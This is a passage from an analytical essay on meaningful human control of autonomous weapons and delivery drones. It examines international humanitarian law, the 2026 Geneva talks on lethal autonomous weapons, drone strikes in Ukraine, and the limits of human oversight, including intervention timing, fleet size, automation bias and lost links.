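*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Clapp gives the example of power stations in Ukraine, which the legal scholar Michael Schmitt considers lawful targets if disabling them brings a clear military advantage and the civilian harm is not excessive. The attacker has to count people who may die later because a hospital loses electricity.

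*Precautions* are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not one.

An autonomous drone affects each duty differently. Software may recognise a tank quite reliably, which helps with distinction. But it cannot judge how much destroying the tank would contribute to the campaign at that time, so a person has to weigh proportionality before launch, using a guess about who will be nearby. The duty to cancel an attack also has much less effect when nobody is watching, because a commander who receives no picture cannot see a reason to cancel.

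None of the three duties expressly requires a person to supervise the weapon. Supporters of a new treaty see this as a gap. Opponents say the duties are enough because they already bind whoever launches the weapon.

### Weapons reviews

Long before any attack, states must also review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, as the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in Geneva. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All 27 EU members are parties to the Protocol.

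For a drone that circles over an area and dives on vehicles, the reviewers would ask roughly the following:

- Does a treaty or customary rule ban this type of weapon?
- Does it cause injuries or suffering beyond what its military purpose requires?
- Can soldiers direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects?

Autonomy matters most for the last question. To answer it, reviewers need to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a howitzer and whether it does worse in snow or smoke. If the drone performs well over open fields and badly in towns, they can approve it for use over open fields only. The army must then turn that limit into orders that a crew will follow.

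The review has some weaknesses as a safeguard for human control. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The reviewers judge normal and expected use, so they cannot approve or stop a particular attack. Software also changes after the review. If an update in October teaches the drone to recognise lorries as well as tanks, the review completed in May provides little evidence about how it recognises lorries. A careful state would repeat the review, but governments have not agreed on when an update requires that. After the Geneva talks of 2026, France and the United States named reviews of modified systems as an issue still unresolved.

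### The experts' text

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements do not bind states. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, records the chair announcing that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

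The group first had to define an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, defines it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair put two clarifications on record before the final adoption.

First, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designer's purpose. The drone with two modes is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text, because it can attack by itself. The same drone is still eligible for EU funding under Article 10(6), because it also allows human control.

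Under the second clarification, a system seems to fall outside the definition if it is limited to a "specific group of targets" that planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation of tanks. If planners choose only a category, such as all tanks in a valley, and the system selects which ones to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

Paragraph 36 deals with human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final week, lists what the draft contained:

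- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the type of target, the area, the time, the scale and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the limits of the mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

This list is much more concrete than anything in Article 10(6), where the word "meaningful" gives a funding official almost nothing to check. The official could use the list to check a design.

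The adopted version is weaker, judging by what delegations said afterwards. Austria complained that a few states had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

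The draft referred to "human judgement and control". A later version changed this to "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Human Rights Watch had urged states to apply the word to both terms. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the text does make this clear, the change matters little unless someone quotes the phrase alone.

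States also disagree about how much control the words require. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that the words create no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Italy understood the text to allow judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Austria holds that humans must always remain in control. States probably reached consensus on paragraph 36 without agreeing on what it requires. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises the same possibility about the definition in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

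### What the Red Cross wanted added

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two further rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had contained the second rule.

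The argument for the second rule is that information about some targets quickly goes out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. An attacker who launches a drone at noon against a bus full of troops may hit it at one o'clock, when it is full of commuters. A tank does not change use in this way, although by one o'clock it may be beside a school or its crew may be trying to surrender. The rule would therefore reduce mistakes about what the target is, but it would not address the risk to people nearby. It would also rule out autonomous attacks on bridges and supply lorries, which helps explain why an army might resist it.

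The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and a sensor that reacts to a human shape cannot determine whether force is necessary. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific ban on these weapons.

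The EU condition is considerably milder than the ICRC's position. The ICRC would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, while the EU condition only withholds funding from those that do not allow human control.

### The November Review Conference

The experts' report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. The main positions, from the September statements and the conference itself, were these:

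| | On new binding rules | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now | Humans must always remain in control |
| France | Open to a mandate to negotiate, but willing to accept less | Humans exercise control; experts should work on the missing details |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | Control and judgement help states comply with existing law |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Important, but each state should choose its forms and methods |
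| ICRC | Negotiate binding rules at once | Meaningful human control, with a ban on targeting people |

EU members shared the goal but differed in urgency. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that led the push for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count included states that were only open to negotiating a treaty.

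The talks ended on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Jurist also names the United States. The conference agreed only that the experts should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

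Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That is fair to the extent that the experts are now tasked with writing an instrument, while their previous mandate covered only its elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so states that objected to a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The preamble to the European Defence Fund regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes eligibility for funding subject to developments in international law. A treaty ban that bound the member states would therefore tighten the first exclusion without any change to Article 10(6). But the Fund runs only until the end of 2027, a year before the experts are due to finish.

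### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two cases from the war in Ukraine can be considered in light of these texts. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article arguing for a treaty, describes both, citing New Scientist for the first and the New York Times for the second.

In 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people, but Clapp mentions a United Nations report that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 may have operated autonomously in Libya in 2020. The quoted evidence that AI identified the targets near Bakhmut comes from Kokhanovskyy, and drone makers have a commercial reason to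 describe such products as highly autonomous.

If the description is accurate, people chose the area in which software selected the victims. Such a system is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, unless the crew had already identified those soldiers as a group. It would also be the clearest candidate for exclusion from the Defence Fund. Its maker could still apply for funding by adding a confirmation mode, or by arguing that choosing the area was itself control over selection.

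The description leaves out facts needed to judge whether the attack was lawful. If the field on the front line contained only enemy soldiers, the drones were unlikely to hit a civilian, but they could still have attacked soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The claim that everything in the area will be dead is hard to reconcile with the duty to spare those soldiers, unless the software could recognise them.

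In the second case, from July 2026, a Russian drone resembling a small model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. According to the forensic analysis that Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports, it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

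Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a particular victim. But by his account, the drone does not seem to have mistaken the civilians for propane tanks. It hit, or came down near, a building on the way. If so, the failure was in navigation, and better human control over "selection and engagement" might not have prevented it. A pilot with live video might have steered over the building, and a more careful planner might have rejected a petrol station with people around it.

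The operators aimed the drone at tanks of gas. The second exclusion covers only strikes "against humans", so it would not bar a similar weapon from EU research money. The ICRC's proposed limit would have prohibited the attack, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature. Under existing law, the tanks were a lawful target only if they made an effective contribution to military action, for instance by supplying troops.

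### Is choosing beforehand a form of control?

In both attacks, people made their last decisions before launch. The hardest question about meaningful human control is whether those decisions amount to control, and neither Article 10(6) nor the Geneva text settles it.

Supporters of control before launch can point to artillery. A gunner cannot call back a shell, yet people still regard shells as under human control because the gunner chose where they would land. Clapp notes that some one-way attack drones work much like cruise missiles. On the supporters' view, a commander who tells a drone to attack tanks in a specific valley between 14:00 and 14:10 has made every decision that matters.

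A commander who sends a drone to search for a category of target, such as tanks, is only partly comparable to a gunner who picks a place and accepts what is there. The commander depends on how the software identifies a tank as well as on the map. The longer the drone searches, the less useful the commander's knowledge of the area becomes.

The time limit strongly affects the risk to civilians. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 4% during a five-minute attack and about 95% if the drone circles for six hours. The target type, area and software are the same in both cases, but over six hours civilians whom nobody had considered will almost certainly enter the valley.

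So choosing a type, an area and a time can be real control, but only if the choices are narrow enough for the commander to know roughly what the drone will meet. Four conditions would make the claim credible:

- The commander has recent information about who and what is in the area.
- The time is short enough for that information to stay true.
- Tests have shown how the software performs against this kind of target in these surroundings.
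- The drone cannot widen its own limits and does something harmless when they run out.

A twenty-minute attack on warships in the open sea could meet all four conditions. A six-hour hunt for lorries on a road that farmers also use fails at least the second. The conditions are much harder to meet for attacks on people, because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by dropping a rifle, and information from before launch cannot include that change.

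Baum and Laux's category of anticipatory involvement fits control before launch fairly well, but it requires people to inspect how the system behaved and revise its limits. A one-way drone destroys itself, so if it sent no data, there may be very little to inspect. If an army never learns what its drones hit, it can keep setting limits without finding out whether they work.

The draft's limits on type of target, area, time and number of attacks suggest that most states accept decisions before launch as part of human control. The draft also added the ability to deactivate the weapon. A drone with no link cannot be deactivated remotely, so it would need a timer or a boundary that somebody sets before launch to disarm it.

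### Responsibility when nobody saw the target

Defenders of existing law argue that the person who launches an autonomous drone remains responsible for what it does. Commanders must take precautions with any weapon, and they should not launch a drone if they do not know how it will behave. Russia similarly maintains that humanitarian law already applies in full. An advantage of this argument is that commanders cannot excuse themselves by saying the machine made the decision.

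Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this responsibility is largely theoretical. If a drone flies behind enemy lines without a communications link, nobody can establish afterwards what its sensors detected or why it attacked. International criminal law generally requires intent, and a commander who approved an attack on fuel tanks did not intend to kill the people sheltering nearby. He therefore considers prosecution unlikely. He also objects that the experts' text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

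His reply is strong when applied to war crimes. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who uses a drone knowing that its software misidentifies one vehicle in fifty takes a risk, but does not know that this drone will hit a family car.

It is weaker for the other duties. A state can breach the duty to take precautions even if nobody wanted civilians to die. Whether it has done so depends on what the planners knew and could feasibly have checked, which investigators can judge from decisions made before launch. They do not need the drone's last picture to establish that a commander set a six-hour search over a busy road, or used software that nobody had tested in towns.

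Courts need a record of the decisions made before a drone is launched. If an army had to log the target type, the area, the time limit, the latest information about civilians and the name of the person who approved these decisions, a court could judge the launch even if nobody saw the strike. A record would not resolve the hardest case, in which a commander sets narrow limits based on good information and tested software, but the drone still kills someone for a reason nobody foresaw. There may then be nobody at fault, and the law on individual responsibility has little to offer the victim's family.

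## When a person can intervene in time

EU rules on civil drones, high-risk AI and defence funding use different words for a person's ability to intervene, but none of those words specify how much time the person needs, what they have to see, or how many other drones they may be watching. A person can therefore meet the wording and still be unable to prevent an injury.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break effective oversight down into four conditions. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold:

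| Condition | Meaning | For someone overseeing a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A working link and a command that changes the outcome |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when | A current picture and an early, intelligible alert |
| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it through | A manageable workload and enough rest to stay attentive |
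| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do what the role requires | Authority to stop a flight, and no penalty for using it |

All four are necessary, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A rested pilot who sees the situation perfectly still cannot intervene without a working link to the drone.

A person can have a control and still lack causal power over the system. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to affect the system, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". A "return home" command that takes effect only after the drone has dropped its package would be a pseudo-option for a pilot who sees a child below.

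Epistemic access includes knowing what data goes into the software. Sterz and colleagues point out that the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act include interpreting a system's output but not its input. A pilot whose screen reads "garden clear" also needs to know whether there was rain on the camera lens.

A conscientious person can still lack self-control in this sense. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The remedy is to redesign the job, because it will stay dull even if people are told to concentrate harder.

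Article 14 regulates actions more than motives, so it has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions. But an employer can easily undermine them. If the medicine company pays its pilot a bonus for punctual deliveries, the bonus conflicts with the pilot's duty to abort doubtful drops. Having to justify decisions may make people more attentive, but someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. In the opinion article *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that systems penalise the person who overrides them.

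Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. For a moving drone, part of the answer can be calculated, because a person has only a limited time to intervene.

### Twelve seconds

In this example with invented figures, a delivery drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a roofer on a scaffold. An alert sounds in the control room when the drone is 240 metres away, which leaves 12 seconds to intervene before it reaches the roofer.

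| Stage | Duration | Total time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot notices the alert | 2 s | 2 s | 200 m |
| The pilot understands the problem | 4 s | 6 s | 120 m |
| The pilot decides what to do | 3 s | 9 s | 60 m |
| The link carries the command | 1 s | 10 s | 40 m |
| The drone stops | 3 s | 13 s | None |

The intervention takes 13 seconds, so it comes 1 second late, even though nobody makes a mistake and all the equipment works. The pilot is "able to intervene" throughout, in the sense that a command would reach the drone.

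This calculation cautiously assumes that the drone keeps its full speed until the end of the last stage. If it braked evenly over those three seconds, it would cover 30 metres instead of 60 and stop 10 metres short of the roofer. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers 10 metres in half a second, so a pilot who took more than half a second longer to understand the alert would still be too late.

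The risk-assessment method that EASA accepts divides the task of avoiding crewed aircraft into similar functions: detect, decide, command, execute and a feedback loop to check that the command has worked. The illustration leaves no time for that check or for a second attempt.

Small changes can decide the outcome:

| Change | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | 13 s | 1 s late |
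| The alert comes at 300 m | 15 s | 13 s | 2 s to spare |
| The drone flies at 15 m/s | 16 s | 13 s | 3 s to spare |
| A prepared "stop" command cuts deciding to 1 s | 12 s | 11 s | 1 s to spare |
| The alert arrives 2 s late | 10 s | 13 s | 3 s late |
| The pilot is busy and takes 8 s to notice | 12 s | 19 s | 7 s late |

Flying more slowly is the most dependable of these changes, and it would probably shorten the stopping time too. It adds little to the flight time. The eight-kilometre medicine flight takes 6 minutes 40 seconds at 20 metres per second and just under 9 minutes at 15. Slowing down only near buildings would add less.

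Earlier alerts will more often be unnecessary, because at 300 metres the roofer is smaller in the camera image and has more time to move out of the way. A prepared command helps only where the same response is nearly always right. Stopping in mid-air, for example, suits a multicopter approaching a scaffold, but a fixed-wing drone cannot hover.

Under the remote oversight that EASA has proposed, the pilot does other work until an alarm sounds, so the busy pilot in the last row is the normal case. A regulator that allows this arrangement should expect the pilot to take much longer than two seconds to notice, and should require alerts early enough to allow for that delay.

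### Fan-out

The pilot may also be responsible for other drones. Researchers estimate how many drones one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used to calculate a theoretical best fleet size for an experiment:

fan-out = (time a drone can fly unattended ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. The pilot can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each while the first flies unattended, then return to the first as its 60 seconds run out.

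This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the pilot of five such drones works without a pause and that only one drone needs attention at a time. In practice, drones can need attention simultaneously. If each of the five needs it at random for a fifth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With three drones, the figure is about 10%. The real figures are higher, because a drone that has to wait continues to need attention.

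Two simultaneous alerts are enough to cause an accident. If two drones are each 12 seconds from a person when the alerts sound, the pilot spends nine seconds noticing, understanding and deciding about the first. The second drone needs the remaining three seconds to stop, which leaves the pilot no time to decide about it.

Alerts also tend to arrive together because they have common causes. A gust front, a satellite navigation failure or a helicopter crossing the area can affect every drone in the fleet within the same minute. EASA recommends examining failures that could affect all the drones in a group that fly relative to one another, such as those in light shows. The same advice makes sense for any fleet with a single pilot, even if its drones fly separate routes. An operator that bases its staffing on average attention times will have too few people when many drones need attention at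 once.

### Two experiments with fleets

Xu and colleagues tested six experienced pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, on a simulated building inspection. Each pilot wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of a city centre, and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. Each session included seven minutes of simulated flight. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next.

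| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of safety fell sharply as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, then barely changed. Their awareness of the mission fell much less, so a pilot could have a fairly good idea of how the job was going without knowing which drones were in trouble. One licensed pilot called 5 drones comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

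These numbers are rough because the experiment had only six pilots and scores varied widely. Larger fleets also had proportionally more satellite navigation faults, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more drones from that of more faults. The drop in points per drone may partly reflect a shortage of points to cover, since 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 available.

An earlier study found almost the opposite. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six working pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. In hour-long simulations over the Dallas–Fort Worth area, each pilot first supervised about 30 drones in flight and later an average of 76. Workload, measured by sensors on the pilots' bodies, generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between sessions. The pilots answered more than 92% of the questions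 about the situation correctly. The researchers' workload model, which they had adapted to this kind of supervision, predicted overload in both sessions. Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

The findings are compatible because the pilots had different tasks. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study launched drones, rerouted them and sometimes steered them by hand, so every extra drone brought more work. Wing's drones handled their own deliveries, and the company's pilots mostly watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, which does not take much more work as the number of drones grows. Those pilots could intervene only by pausing further departures or ordering a drone to land, and the researchers left the landing order out of the experiment.

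A pilot may be able to watch 76 drones, but the study provides little evidence that a pilot could rescue any one of them. The encounters with crewed aircraft did not call for a pause, and only the change in the weather, near the end of each session, required action. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer about two minutes after the weather report changed, apparently because they had not noticed the change or had not reacted to it. Three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. The pilots did better in the second session, even though it had more drones, probably because they had learned to expect the change. The 92% figure obscures this failure because most of the questions came when no action was needed.

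Wing's role is another reason for caution, since it helped design the study and has a commercial interest in high ratios. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing drone teams, is less optimistic about large teams. It argues that a person giving commands one at a time cannot keep choosing routes, resolving collisions and recovering broken radio links at that scale.

Better alerts could help people notice changes they might otherwise miss, like the one in the weather. In an experiment reported in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones with visual signals, touch signals or both. Touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without adding to their workload. Such signals could shorten the time it takes to notice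 an alert, but they would do less to speed up understanding, which is the longest stage in the illustration.

### Taking over from automation

A pilot who takes control of a drone that has been flying itself must first work out what it is doing. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In the "out-of-the-loop" problem, a person who has had little to do loses track of the situation and so reacts too slowly. In a "mode error", the person misjudges which mode the drone is in, so the drone does something they didn't expect. For example, a pilot might push the stick left while the drone is still following its programmed route, and lose two seconds working out why it doesn't turn.

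A pilot who takes over one drone can also lose track of the others. In an early version of Xu and colleagues' display, the view zoomed in on and followed any drone the pilot selected. This made it quicker to take control, but pilots complained that they lost their overview of the mission, so the researchers switched to a gentler zoom. The system let pilots steer only one drone at a time by hand, while the others flew on, returned home or held position.

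One pilot in these sessions said that when a drone lost its satellite position, they steered it by hand to a more open space and then resumed the automatic mission. Another pilot thought manual control was no longer sensible with 15 drones and preferred to "just let it go".

That is a reasonable way to cope, but it changes the pilot's job. A pilot who supervises flights with five drones will, with fifteen, mostly handle exceptions that the software reports. A company could grow from five drones to fifteen without changing its type of equipment or job titles, and the pilot might still count as the remote pilot of every drone.

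### Automation bias and its opposite

Even with enough time and an open link, people may trust the software when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

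In the easier trials, participants could check the advice by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they heard that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the experiment cannot prove this, partly because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

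Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is probably far too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and an AI gave the advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 trials. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to switch.

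Rejecting a system's correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets' result may understate the risk of error for an officer approving drone strikes, for two reasons. First, the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which Sterz and colleagues list as a possible safeguard against being swayed by a machine. On a targeting screen, the software usually marks an object before the officer has formed a view. Second, the experiment measured only how people respond to wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when no alert comes. Failing to act is probably the more dangerous error for a pilot who waits for alarms.

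More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense, because someone who has seen 2,000 correct alerts has little reason to check the next one.

### European delivery pilots

European delivery companies have used one pilot for several drones, but exact ratios are hard to find. The Irish company Manna supervised its flights from a hub in Dublin. Staff there followed several missions on large screens and could intervene, according to Irish Tech News. The Irish Examiner's *Drone delivery firm Manna seeks permission to fly in Cork airspace* describes it as common for one pilot to fly several drones at once beyond the pilot's sight.

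This practice has since stopped in Ireland. Manna announced a pause in June, after more than 300,000 deliveries (sUAS News, *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations*, 2026). The company blamed the lack of a clear national framework and its dependence on local planning decisions, not the rules on pilots.

Manna relied on built-in safeguards as well as its pilots. The Irish Times' *Trailblazer Manna faces challenges in battle for drone delivery dominance* (2026) reports that its drones had eight motors and needed only four to fly, with backup flight computers and batteries and an emergency parachute. These protect people on the ground from failures that no pilot could correct in time, but not from a fully working drone that lowers a package onto them.

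The same article explains that Manna held an operator certificate and, within set limits, did not need the Irish authority to approve its flight plans. The number of drones per pilot therefore depended largely on the company's own procedures, which the authority had examined when it granted the certificate. Neither definition in EU drone law sets a maximum. In the United States, *GURU* notes, civil rules for small drones require a waiver for a pilot to fly more than one at a time.

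A presentation by EUROCONTROL (2025), the European air traffic organisation, described a simple flight beyond the pilot's sight that still needed several roles and screens. It presented one person supervising several drones as "enhanced human supervision supported by automation". The industry hopes for this, and Wing's results make it plausible for routine flights. But giving each person more drones improves supervision only if the automation removes more work than the extra drones add, and an operator has to demonstrate that for its busiest minutes as well as its average ones.

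### Lost links and jamming

When the radio connection fails, the overseer usually loses causal power and epistemic access together, and the drone follows the response programmed before take-off:

| Programmed response | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and try to reconnect | The drone is briefly behind a hill | The battery is nearly empty |
| Fly home | The return route is clear | Satellite navigation has failed too |
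| Land at once | There is an empty field below | There is a road below |
| Cut the motors and open a parachute | The drone is about to leave its planned area | There is a crowd below |

Operators can combine these responses, for instance by having the drone hover for 20 seconds and then fly home. A single response rarely suits a whole eight-kilometre route, so a careful planner would set different ones for the fields, the road and the village.

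Jamming is harder to plan for than an ordinary fault. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the signals a drone needs from its controller or from navigation satellites. EASA's containment requirements, described earlier, include limits on how often a drone may leave its planned area per flight hour. Such rates make sense for faults like broken antennas, but they cannot be used to predict when someone will switch on a jammer because a drone is overhead.

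Jamming also affects every drone within range, so it can trigger the simultaneous alerts that prevent one operator from handling several drones. If five drones lose their links at once and fly home, their routes may converge over the same depot. EASA expects an operator flying several drones at once to have a strategy for keeping them apart, although its risk assessment does not yet cover collisions between drones.

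A drone needs its pilot more when its satellite signal is jammed. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, pilots whose drone lost its satellite position could use the three-dimensional model only for rough positioning and needed the camera for precise steering. If a jammer also blocks the radio link, the pilot loses the camera picture and the controls just when the drone cannot navigate on its own and most needs help. The law's definition of a remote pilot makes no provision for this situation.

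Armies constantly face the question of whether a person can intervene in time. NATO plans to guard 3,500 kilometres of its eastern border with sensors and drone fleets. TechRadar reports in *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* that human operators will have the final say on strikes but won't fly each drone. The US Army major who manages the project's data network said, "We don't have a million pilots."

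If a drone needs an operator's approval to attack, an enemy can block that approval by jamming the link. If the drone then holds its fire, civilians are safer but the border is less well defended. If it attacks anyway, human approval is required only while the link works. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no operator link for an enemy to jam. Any army whose enemy has good jammers will be tempted to use such drones for the same reason. A promise of human approval means little unless the army also specifies what its drones do when approval cannot reach them.

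*GURU* cites an American military programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. The programme included trials without communications or satellite navigation. Those trials concern whether the aircraft can continue under earlier instructions, and they do not show that the commander could supervise them while communications were down.

### Does the overseer only take the blame?

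Critics argue that human oversight often protects companies and authorities more than the public. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without specifying what the human can do. They quote Ben Green, who studied policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. A drone company could similarly avoid accountability by assigning one employee to monitor forty flights and blaming that employee for an accident.

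Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse in decision tasks and better in creative ones. Combining the two tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the human and to improve it elsewhere.

This counts against putting a person in charge of everything, because a pilot who overrules good collision-avoidance software will probably cause more accidents than they prevent. It also supports oversight where people know something the software does not, such as that there is a school fair beside the landing site. Comparison with "the better of the two" is also a demanding test for a safety measure, because a pilot who slightly worsens average performance but prevents one fatal crash may well be worth having.

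There is also some evidence that people catch errors. Sterz and colleagues cite a study in which staff at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a pilot could rescue a lost drone. In both cases the overseer had time, useful information that the software lacked, and a way to act on it, though neither case proves that a delivery pilot would save the roofer.

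The charge therefore holds against many particular arrangements, but not against oversight in general. Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to identify the arrangements it holds against, because the first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility. The pilot in the illustration could not have stopped the drone in time and so, on their account, was not responsible for the roofer's injury. The responsibility lies with whoever chose the speed, the alert distance and the number of drones per pilot, provided they could have known the consequences. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account is not a blueprint for legal responsibility.

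The case would be different if the alert had come 600 metres away and the pilot had been watching a football match. The pilot would then have had 30 seconds to respond and needed only 13. To distinguish the two cases after an accident, investigators need the time of the alert, the time of the command and a record of what else was on the pilot's screen. If the company keeps only the drone's position and the pilot's name, the pilot may be blamed without evidence that they could have prevented the accident.

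## Testing whether oversight works

After an accident, investigators with good logs can work out whether the pilot had a real chance to prevent it, but an aviation authority needs to know this beforehand. Suppose the medicine company asks to put one pilot in charge of five drones. It can show the authority a manual, training certificates and a working stop command, or evidence of how its pilots performed when something went wrong. EU law does not specify which of these is enough.

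### Checklists and trials

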